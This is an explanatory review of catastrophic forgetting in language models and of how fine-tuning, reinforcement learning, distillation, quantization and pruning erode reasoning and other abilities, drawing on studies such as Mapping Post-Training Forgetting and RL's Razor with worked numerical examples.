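# Catastrophic Forgetting and the Costs of Distillation, Quantization and Pruning for Reasoning in Language Models

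## How models are specialised and made smaller

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict what comes next from a very large body of text. Developers usually modify it after this first training. Some train it further on narrower material, such as legal or medical documents, to make it better at one job. Others reduce running costs by training a small model to imitate the large one (distillation), storing the model's numbers with fewer bits (quantization), or deleting some of the numbers (pruning). The same numbers support many abilities, so improving one ability or reducing running costs can weaken other abilities. The model's headline score may not show these losses.

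The loss can be large and easy to miss when a model is tested on only a few abilities. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that after further training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family improved by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and by 0.7% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. Compression can also harm some abilities much more than others. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that four-bit storage reduced models' performance by only 1% to 3% on planning workflows and calling software tools, but reduced their accuracy by 10% to 15% in applied settings such as text games and simulated science experiments.

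### Weights, activations and the attention cache

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. A model's size is usually given as its approximate number of weights, so a "7B" model has about 7 billion. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes when turning an input into an output, and they vary with the input.

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They write one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, called its "key" and its "value". This store, known as the attention cache or KV cache, grows with every token. That matters most for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, before they answer.

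The usual uncompressed baseline is BF16, which uses 16 bits per number. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes in BF16 and about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits, plus a small overhead. The notation W4A4KV4 means that weights, activations and the key-value cache each use four bits per number, while W4A16 means four-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

### Training a model further

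A model's first training, on raw text, is called pretraining, and all later training is called post-training. The most common kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with fixed example answers, written by people or by another model, and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe the two main uses of SFT as making a model better at following instructions and adapting it to a field such as medicine, law or finance.

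In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For a mathematics problem, the score may depend only on whether the final number is right. On-policy data is text generated by the model being trained. RL uses such data by design, while most SFT examples come from other sources.

In distillation, a student model learns either to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token or to reproduce text that the teacher wrote. The second method is SFT on examples written by a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to pass on the abilities of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to other models, fine-tuning existing Qwen models and models from Meta's Llama family on 800,000 curated samples from R1 (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*). These R1-distilled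 models have from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Many experiments on compression use them because anyone can download them and they reason at length.

Both training and compression shift the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over every possible outcome x, and the result is zero only when P and Q agree everywhere. Suppose an original model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and its fine-tuned version gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.23 with the original model as P and 0.31 with the tuned model as P, so the choice of P has to be stated with the number.

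### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks can lose old abilities abruptly when they learn something new. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this with a small network. They trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it had learned them thoroughly, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of the old sums right.

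People forget too, but usually more slowly. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then taught them new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first pairs gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, the forgetting was again sudden, and Roger Ratcliff found the same in other networks in 1990. The effect became known as catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting.

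French traces catastrophic forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalise to inputs it was not trained on. A unit with only two weights shows how sharing leads to overwriting. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5. If it is then trained only on the input (1, 0), with a target output of 0, w₁ falls to 0 and w₂ stays at 0.5, because only w₁ affects the output for this input. The unit gets the new item right, but its output for the old one drops from 1 to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would have satisfied both items, and training on the two together would have pushed w₂ towards 1, but training on the new item alone did not. This is why mixing old examples into the new training, known as rehearsal or replay, helps.

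Early remedies mostly tried to make the network's internal patterns for different items overlap less. They reduced forgetting, but French notes that networks with such sparse patterns generalised less well to new examples.

A later approach left the patterns alone and protected the weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reasoned that a large network has many settings of its weights that solve a task equally well, so a good solution for a new task B probably lies close to the existing solution for task A. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, looks for it by minimising

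L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᴀ,ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᴀ,ᵢ is its value after task A. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value. Fᵢ, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much weight i mattered to task A, and a larger Fᵢ makes the pull stronger. The constant λ sets how much task A counts overall.

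Setting the penalty separately for each parameter proved essential. In one test, the network had to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled differently for each task. With ordinary training, it forgot the earlier shuffles. Penalising changes to all parameters equally prevented this but left too little freedom to learn the next shuffle, while individual penalties allowed the network to do both. On sequences of ten Atari video games, where a total score of 10 would mean human level or better on every game, ordinary training never scored above 1 because learning each new game made the network forget the last. Agents trained with individual penalties learned to play several games.

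Modern language models forget despite having billions of weights. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. The worst of its three nutrition models, built on Qwen3-8B, acknowledged 99.6% of queries that were not about food before fine-tuning and 10.7% afterwards. Forgetting can also make the specialised skill less useful. For example, a model that has become better at mathematics but worse at following instructions may fail when a user asks for a solution written only in lowercase letters.

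### Rounding and removing weights

Quantization and pruning change the weights directly, with no new task competing for them. The damage depends on how large the changes are and which weights they affect.

In its simplest form, quantization lays an evenly spaced grid over a set of numbers and moves each number to the nearest grid point. With b bits there are 2^b points, and Liu and colleagues give the distance between neighbours as

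step size = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

For example, the four weights −0.7, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 span a range of 1.5. With four bits, a grid that starts at the smallest weight has 16 points, spaced 1.5/15 = 0.1 apart. Every weight happens to fall on a point, so nothing changes. With two bits, the grid has only four points, at −0.7, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The weight 0.1 rounds to 0.3, which triples it and makes it indistinguishable from the weight that was already 0.3.

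One extreme value can do similar harm at four bits. A fifth weight of 8.0 would widen the range to 8.7 and the step to 0.58. The grid would then run −0.7, −0.12, 0.46, 1.04 and so on up to 8.0. The nearest point to 0.1 is −0.12, so rounding would change that weight's sign.

| Original weight | Four bits | Two bits | Four bits, after adding 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.12 |
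| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.04 |

Engineers limit the harm from outliers by giving each small group of weights its own grid, so that an extreme value coarsens the grid only for its own group. Liu and colleagues used groups of 128 in their weight-only tests. Activations are harder to handle because they change with every input, so the software has to fit a grid to them as the model runs. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ improve on plain rounding by using calibration data, which is sample text that engineers run through the model to see which errors matter.

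Pruning sets weights to zero or removes them, and sparsity is the share of weights pruned. A crude rule drops the weights that are smallest in magnitude. At 50% sparsity, it would keep −0.7 and 0.8 from the example and zero the other two. But a weight's effect also depends on the activation it multiplies. A weight of 0.1 that regularly multiplies an activation of 50 contributes 5 to the sum, while a weight of 0.8 that multiplies an activation of 1 contributes only 0.8. Better methods, such as SparseGPT and Wanda, therefore take activations into account as well. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim for a single layer as choosing the pruned weights Ŵ that minimise ‖(W − Ŵ)X‖², where W is the original weights and X is the activations produced by the calibration text. The choice of calibration text affects the result, because ordinary web pages may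 exercise different weights from worked mathematics.

The position of the zeros also affects speed. Pruning is most flexible when it can zero any weight, but hardware gains little from the scattered zeros that result. Some methods therefore remove whole channels, or zero two weights in every block of four, a regular pattern that suitable chips can use to run faster.

### Tests of reasoning

The same few tests recur throughout research on reasoning models:

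- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, sets difficult competition problems for secondary-school students.
- MATH-500 has 500 competition-style mathematics problems, some easy and some hard.
- GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- GPQA asks graduate-level science questions, and many studies use its hardest subset, GPQA-Diamond.
- LiveCodeBench asks for working programs.

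Long problems can reveal compression damage that short ones miss, because small errors accumulate. Suppose compression lowers a model's chance of getting any single step right from 99.9% to 99%. Over five steps, the chance of a flawless solution drops from 99.5% to 95.1%, which might barely show up on a short test. Over 100 steps, it drops from 90.5% to 36.6%. This calculation overstates the danger for real reasoning models, which can go back and correct mistakes, but it shows why a compressed model may look intact on GSM8K and damaged on AIME.

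AIME scores vary widely between runs, partly because the 2024 edition has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Models also choose their tokens partly at random, so the score depends on the random seed, the number that starts this process. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs on small tests like AIME. In their standardised comparison, the smallest R1-distilled Qwen model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 points on MATH-500. Running a model on different computers could change its AIME score by as much as 8 points. They recommend at least ten runs. A three-point loss in a single run on AIME 2024 is therefore weak evidence of any damage. Liu and colleagues instead pooled the problems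 from 2022 to 2025 into a set of 120, so each problem is worth 0.8 points.

### What a lower score can mean

Even when a drop in score is well outside the noise, its cause is still unclear. The model may have lost the ability, it may still have the ability but no longer use it, or it may have been working towards a correct answer that it never gave. The cause affects how much work a repair takes, because a model needs new training to regain a lost ability but may need only a better prompt to use one it still has.

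Researchers noticed early that a network that gives a wrong answer may still retain some of what it learned. French describes a "savings" test from the 1980s, which measures how long a network takes to relearn what it seems to have forgotten. Networks often relearned very quickly, so much of the old learning must have survived, though later work found networks that had lost more of it.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. When a model moved on to a second task, its accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps. The experimenters then tested how much accuracy could be recovered by retraining it on half of the first task's data. Recovery was close to 100% throughout those 150 steps and still 96% at the end of training on the second task, so almost all of the apparent loss came from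 losing access to knowledge the model still had.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) worked out how a model can lose access to facts in this way. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies that resembled only B. Recall of A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts. Recall then partly recovered, although the model never saw A again, before beginning a slow, lasting decline.

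Their explanation is that the new answers all lie in one part of the vocabulary, so early training shifts the model's internal states for every fact, old and new, towards that part. The facts in A keep their positions relative to one another, but answers of the new kind now score higher than the correct ones. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the common shift makes them harder to tell apart. Because a normalisation step holds the overall size of each internal state constant, further training then undoes the shift, and the model can recall A again. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating throughout, and these cause the final decline. In a model trained on the invented biographies, subtracting the common shift removed the collapse, which is good evidence that the shift caused it. It is less clear how much of the forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning works this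 way, because the effect depends on the new answers being concentrated in one part of the vocabulary.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports compatible findings for fine-tuning on narrow data. Outputs change fast, while internal representations decay slowly as noise builds up over many updates. In the period between these changes, a model behaves as if it had lost an ability that a different prompt can still bring out. A single accuracy measurement cannot show whether a model is in that period.

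Long reasoning is especially prone to unfinished answers. Every test limits the number of tokens, and a model that reaches the limit without committing to an answer normally scores zero for that problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lowering the limit reduced the scores of even uncompressed models. Compression can make a model exceed even a generous limit. Nguyen and colleagues removed 60% of the weights from the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model and tested it on the harder problems in MATH-500, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per problem. In 41.4% of the attempts that ran out of tokens, the model's reasoning already contained the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through.

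## Counting what post-training makes a model forget

A benchmark score is an average, so a model can lose many answers without its score falling. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right before further training and 72 afterwards. It may have kept all 70 and added two, or it may have lost 12 and gained 14:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 58 | 12 | 70 |
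| Wrong before training | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

For factual knowledge, remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They counted a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as "backward transfer", or a gain.

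### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most tests of knowledge are multiple-choice, so lucky guesses can make some answers look forgotten and others look newly learned. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. Wrong picks then make up (k − 1)/k of all guesses, so lucky guesses contribute about (1 − a)/(k − 1) to an accuracy of a. On 100 four-option questions, a model with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones guessed about 10 correctly and knew about 60.

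To estimate accidental losses, they multiply the share of lucky answers before training by the share of wrong answers after it, and subtract the result from the raw count F:

F_true = max( F − (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after), 0 )

In the example, the correction is 0.10 × 0.28 = 0.028, which reduces the loss from 12 questions to 9.2. The same correction reduces the gain from 14 to 11.2, so the net change is still two.

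This correction is probably too small. It applies the error rate for all questions to the lucky answers, but a model that guessed on a question once is likely to guess again, with a 75% chance of being wrong. If a model knows the same 60 answers before and after training and guesses the other 40 both times, on average 40 × ¼ × ¾ = 7.5 right answers will turn wrong by chance. The formula subtracts only 3, leaving 4.5 points of apparent forgetting even though the model has forgotten nothing.

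Real models repeat some of their guesses, which makes the error smaller. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, seems to have changed very little in its last round of RL, but its corrected figures were still 1.3% lost and 1.4% gained. Losses of one or two per cent are therefore hard to tell from noise. For weaker models, which guess more, larger losses are likely to be hard to tell from noise too.

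### What each kind of training cost

Harmon and colleagues examined almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks, which cover nearly 100 subject areas. The models reasoned in writing before choosing an option, usually with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The training fell into three broad kinds. Continued pretraining trains a model on more raw text from one field, such as code. Instruction tuning teaches a base model, one that has only been pretrained, to respond to requests. Reasoning training uses SFT or RL to make a model write long solutions.

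The table gives corrected losses and gains as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Models | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning, general models | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B; Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.7–10.8 | 8.2–11.4 |
| Instruction tuning, coding models | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 8.4–13.0 | 7.4–9.3 |
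| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ-32B and three R1-distilled models | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Reasoning training from a mathematics model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Later reasoning training, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Later reasoning training, much varied data | OpenThinker, three versions | 2.9–12.6 | 5.3–9.7 |
| Later reasoning training, much code data | Nemotron code models, 7B and 14B | 14.9–17.7 | 5.8–6.7 |

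Continued pretraining on code made models lose slightly more correct answers than they gained. Continued pretraining on mathematics did more harm, particularly in the liberal arts. The 7-billion-parameter model had answered 74.2% of the liberal arts questions correctly, and 20.0% of all the questions went from right to wrong. Instruction tuning made models lose some correct answers and gain others. In mathematics, 16% to 19% of the questions went from wrong to right for the general Qwen models, perhaps because tuning made them better at using their existing knowledge when given a plain prompt.

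Reasoning training brought the largest gains. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B, gained 22.5% of the mathematics questions and lost 1.5%. Its losses were concentrated in the groups labelled "culture" (15.7%) and "knowledge" (13.2%). These labels are broader than the tasks they cover. The culture group has two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films, and the knowledge group includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. These few tasks have a large effect on the totals because every group has equal weight. Without the two groups, QwQ-32B's average loss would be about 3.5% instead of 5.4%.

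Training instruction-tuned models on a small set of reasoning examples changed them little. With large sets, the results depended heavily on the model and the data. OpenThinker2-32B, trained on a mixture of subjects, lost only 2.9%, while the Nemotron models, trained on code, lost five or six times as much. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics, had the worst result in the study, losing 28.8% and gaining 4.2%. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained these differences. They pooled SFT with RL because the two looked alike in their data, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell whether the training method matters.

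### Averaging the old model with the new one

If post-training has overwritten useful weights, mixing some of the old weights back in might restore what was lost. The simplest form of model merging takes a weighted average of the two versions:

θ_merged = α · θ_before + (1 − α) · θ_after

It needs no training data and almost no computing. In one of the three cases that Harmon and colleagues tried, it worked well. OpenThinker-7B had gained in mathematics over the Qwen model it came from but had lost ground elsewhere. A merge with 80% of the weight on the original kept most of the gain and recovered the losses. These are the estimated percentages of MMLU questions, which cover many academic subjects, that each version knew:

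| | Original Qwen | OpenThinker-7B | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65.3 | 72.1 | 70.1 |
| Liberal arts | 73.0 | 59.2 | 73.3 |
| All groups | 66.1 | 60.0 | 67.3 |

The same recipe failed on OpenThinker3-7B. Giving the original model 80% of the weight produced a merged model that was worse than either of the two models it combined. Compared with OpenThinker3, it lost 28.0% of all questions and gained 4.0%. It often repeated words or phrases without ever giving an answer. Compared with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, merges of that model with its starting checkpoint lost 9.5% to 15.3% of all questions and gained 7.5% to 10.2%.

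Harmon and colleagues were surprised because a 2024 study by Yong Lin and colleagues had compared several remedies for abilities lost in RL from human feedback and found that model averaging worked best. Harmon and colleagues suggest that their pairs of models had diverged more than is usual in merging research, and that merging works better with eight or more models than with two. Neither explanation has been tested on these models, so a developer can only find out whether a merge helps by testing the merged model broadly.

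### Erased or only suppressed

Some answers counted as forgotten may still be in the model. When Harmon and colleagues asked a Qwen coding model who the US president was, it might reply and then write code, sometimes with the answer inside the code, where the scoring program could easily miss it. The coding models appeared to have forgotten a great deal when given the same prompts as instruction-tuned models, but much less after they were shown a few worked examples of the expected format. When the options were numbers, some of the code-reasoning models answered with the number instead of the letter.

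Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan had already proposed an explanation for such cases in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). They suggested that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt sets and then applies the matching ability, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the new data. The model then applies the wrong ability to a prompt that it used to handle. If this is right, making a prompt look less like the fine-tuning data should bring the old ability back. They tried this by translating prompts out of English, the main language of most fine-tuning data, and recovered some of the abilities that had seemed lost.

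Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, measured knowledge separately from the ability to follow an instruction about it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a sequence of tasks and tested the same content in two forms. In the first, the model only had to continue a phrase such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the second, it had to pick Tokyo from a numbered list. After the full sequence, accuracy on general tests had risen by 1.93 points in the first form and fallen by 10.24 points in the second. The model still had the knowledge but had become worse at following instructions.

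They then looked for the part of the network that carried the instruction. They averaged the outputs of each attention head, a small unit that moves information between tokens, over prompts containing worked examples of a task. Next they gave the model prompts with scrambled, misleading examples and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. The "instruction vector" is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads that did most to restore the right answer. In the original model, adding such a vector to a bare question raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 24% to 68%. Removing it from a model that was doing well cut accuracy from 52% to zero.

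After fine-tuning, adding the vector restored the corresponding skill. Jiang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly adds new patterns that overshadow the old ones. The result shows that the other parts of the model needed for the skill had survived, but it is weaker evidence that the tuned model could still produce the right vector on its own, because the experimenters supplied it.

Their experiment also shows why a failed prompt is weak evidence that a model has lost a skill. Putting worked examples in the prompt, a common way to elicit a skill, lowered the tuned model's accuracy by a further 14.67 points on average, even though other methods could recover the skill. A successful prompt is much better evidence, as long as it does not give away the answer or teach the method. It shows that the ability survived, but not that the model will use it when an ordinary user asks.

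### Answers that come and go during training

Comparing a model only before and after training also misses answers that it gains and then loses during training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, first compared 13 published reasoning models with the models they were trained from. On average, 9.5% of all test questions were ones that the original model got right and the reasoning model got wrong. OpenR1-Qwen-7B, for example, raised its OlympiadBench score from 42.5% to 56.6%, but it got 9.2% of the questions wrong that the original model had answered correctly, again as a share of the whole test.

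They then trained three Qwen2.5 models themselves, with RL and with SFT, and saved eight checkpoints, or copies of the weights, during each run. Individual answers flipped between right and wrong from one checkpoint to another. After RL, the general 7-billion-parameter model solved 39.7% of the problems in OlympiadBench, but 58.7% had been solved by at least one checkpoint. They call this 19.0-point difference temporal forgetting. Across models, methods and the three larger tests, it ranged from 6.4 to 56.1 points.

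Guessing accounts for much of the upper end of that range. The 56.1-point figure comes from a model whose final score on GPQA-Diamond was 25.3%. Each question there has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A model that guessed independently at eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 1 − 0.75⁸ = 90% of the questions. The OlympiadBench figures, which range from 15.0 to 19.0 points, are more informative because lucky guesses are much less likely on that benchmark.

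Even on open-ended problems, sampling only one answer per checkpoint exaggerates forgetting, because a model that solves a problem half the time will often be right at one checkpoint and wrong at the next without having learned or forgotten anything. Li and colleagues therefore also drew 64 answers per problem from each checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model and found that the success rate on individual problems did change across checkpoints.

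They turned this into a method called temporal sampling, which spreads a fixed number of attempts over several checkpoints instead of drawing them all from the last one. With 64 attempts per problem, using eight checkpoints raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once by more than 19 percentage points, or about six of the 30 problems. When the most common answer was taken as the final one, accuracy on the same test rose from 13% to over 21%. The method requires storing and running several models, although it also worked with small add-on weights that take up much less space.

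Temporal sampling recovers the answer for the user, but it cannot show that the final model still has the solution, which may exist only in the older checkpoint's weights. To show that an ability is suppressed rather than lost, an experimenter has to recover it from the final model.

### Testing for what remains

Two studies from 2026 do this with better controls. Palit and colleagues, who used invented biographies to show how a common shift can hide facts, also tested OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model. They chose 422 facts that it recalled and trained it on new facts with different answers. In some runs the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and birthplaces, and in others they were about real products and their manufacturers.

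Recall of the old facts collapsed in both cases. It partly recovered as the model learned about the invented people, but it never recovered with the real products. Palit and colleagues attribute this lack of recovery to hints in the product names. A car model's name suggests its maker, so the common shift continues to help with the new facts and training does not undo it.

Although the loss lasted, most of the missing facts had survived training, at least in this one small model. The researchers broke the change in each weight matrix into separate patterns and subtracted the largest one. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while subtracting a random pattern of the same size did nothing. One objection is that the edit partly undoes the training by moving the weights back towards the original model. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled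 more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new ones. The experiment did not test reasoning.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* measures forgetting by relearning speed instead. The researchers trained a small 34-million-parameter network on documents that switched between English and French, then continued on English alone. The network stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps. They saved copies after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps, retrained each on the bilingual text, and measured how quickly its French returned.

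The copy from step 100 recovered almost at once, so its French had only been suppressed. Copies from step 1,000 onwards took almost as long to relearn French as a network that had only ever seen English took to learn it. By the end of the English training, the network also predicted an English sentence hardly any better when it followed a meaningful French passage than when it followed unrelated French sentences. Together, these results are good evidence that the French was erased, because the network behaved much like one that had never learned it.

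The English-only network was an essential control. It learned French faster than a network with random weights because the two languages share structure. If the experimenters had compared their copies only with the random network, they would have mistaken this general advantage for surviving knowledge of French. Relearning speed can therefore show that a specific ability survived only if the model relearns it faster than a similar model that never had it.

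Such a control is hard to find for reasoning, since nearly every large model has seen some mathematics. Retraining can also teach a skill rather than recover it. If a model is retrained on half of a set of invented biographies and then recalls the other half, it must have kept those facts, because one person's birthplace can't be inferred from another's. But a model retrained on half of a set of algebra problems may solve the rest because it has just learned the method.

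The same study suggests how developers could reduce both suppression and erasure. Suppression comes from updates that push in one direction, so after t steps at learning rate η the weights have moved by about ηt. Erasure comes from random updates that partly cancel, which move the weights by about η√t. The time needed for a given movement is therefore proportional to 1/η for suppression and 1/η² for erasure, and experiments at three learning rates matched both predictions. Halving the learning rate should double the time before an old behaviour disappears and quadruple the time before the network loses its basis for that behaviour. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their original values could preserve that basis, though it did not stop the initial suppression. These measurements come from a small network trained by SFT on an artificial grammar. In Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5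 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained to use one code format instead of several, suppression and erasure were separate stages only in some cases.

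## Forgetting under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The question-by-question counts could not separate the effects of SFT and RL, because the published models differed in size, data and starting point. A fair test trains the same starting model with each method on the same prompts, then compares forgetting at equal performance on the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran such a test in *RL's Razor* and found that RL caused far less forgetting. Their explanation is that a new task usually has many solutions, and RL tends to find one close to what the model already does.

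### The RL's Razor experiments

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three tasks: mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calling software tools. They measured forgetting with six benchmarks unrelated to these tasks, which covered common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. In a fourth experiment, they trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model for controlling robots, to pick up a can in a simulator. They measured forgetting by how much worse it became at opening and closing drawers.

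The RL runs on the language model used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt (64 in this case) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The SFT runs trained the model to imitate written solutions, generated by DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The researchers kept one correct solution per problem.

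The researchers trained dozens of models, because a lower learning rate usually reduces both learning and forgetting, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run would prove little. Their SFT grid had 80 combinations of five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009, four batch sizes, two learning-rate schedules, and one or two passes through the data. The RL grid had ten combinations of five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and one or two updates per batch of samples. They plotted each model's new-task score against its old-task score, kept the models within two points of the best available trade-off, and fitted a curve through them. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the SFT results, since SFT had the wider search.

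As new-task accuracy rose, old-task scores stayed almost flat along the RL curves but fell along the SFT curves. The contrast was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a steep loss. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old abilities while new-task accuracy was modest, then lost them quickly as it approached its peak. R1's long solutions may partly explain the mathematics result, because they look very different from what a small instruction-tuned model writes by itself.

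RL also changed the model's internal representations less than SFT did. The researchers took RL and SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task and compared each with the original model, checking whether the same Wikipedia paragraphs had similar representations in both. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the original, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56.

### Distance from the starting model

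Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. RL on language models takes too much compute to run hundreds of trials, so they used a small network instead. It learned to label an image of a digit with any digit of the same parity. An image of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so many patterns of answers were equally correct. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that skill it lost after further training on digits alone. They collected about 500 results for each training method.

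The best predictor was the average KL divergence of the starting model from the tuned model, on prompts from the new task:

E[ KL(π₀ ‖ π) ]

Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the tuned one. Because π₀ comes first, the measure grows most when the tuned model stops giving answers that the starting model favoured. The results for SFT and RL fell on the same curve when plotted against this measure. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that each candidate explained in the small network.

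| What the researchers measured | Share explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL(starting ‖ tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned ‖ starting) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

In the language models, KL(starting ‖ tuned) explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Developers can calculate it during training without old data, which makes it an attractive warning sign.

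The correlation could still arise because RL happens to produce both small KL and little forgetting, so the researchers tested small KL without RL. They used SFT to train the small network on the correct labels closest to its existing answers, and it forgot even less than the RL networks. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network also matched RL. At least in this small setting, SFT causes little forgetting if its examples are close enough to what the network already does. Shenfeld and colleagues do not have a full explanation for why a large shift on one task should damage performance on others.

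They also examined an earlier claim that RL preserves abilities because it changes only a few weights. In their runs, that pattern came from the BF16 number format, which was too coarse to register RL's tiny updates. Training with 32-bit numbers gave the same performance, but the changes were no longer confined to a few weights. A model that forgets little can still be fragile in other ways, and one RL-trained model was more fragile under quantization, as a later section describes.

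### A worked example

Suppose a starting model gives one of three answers to a question: A, which is wrong, with probability 0.70; B, which is right, with probability 0.25; or C, which is also right, with probability 0.05. The three new models below always answer correctly, but they are at different distances from the starting model.

| Model | A | B | C | KL(new ‖ old), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
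| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Right answers kept in proportion | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.20 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.39 |
| C alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. Keeping the right answers in proportion makes each of them 1/0.30 times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln(1/0.30) = 1.20. Training on C alone makes C 1/0.05 times as likely, which gives ln(1/0.05) = 3.00. For any new model q that gives only right answers,

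KL(q ‖ p) = −ln p(S) + KL(q ‖ p_S)

where p is the starting model, S is the set of right answers, and p_S is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. The first term is 1.20 for every such q, so no model can be always right at a lower cost. The second term is zero only when q keeps the old proportions. For C alone it adds another 1.79.

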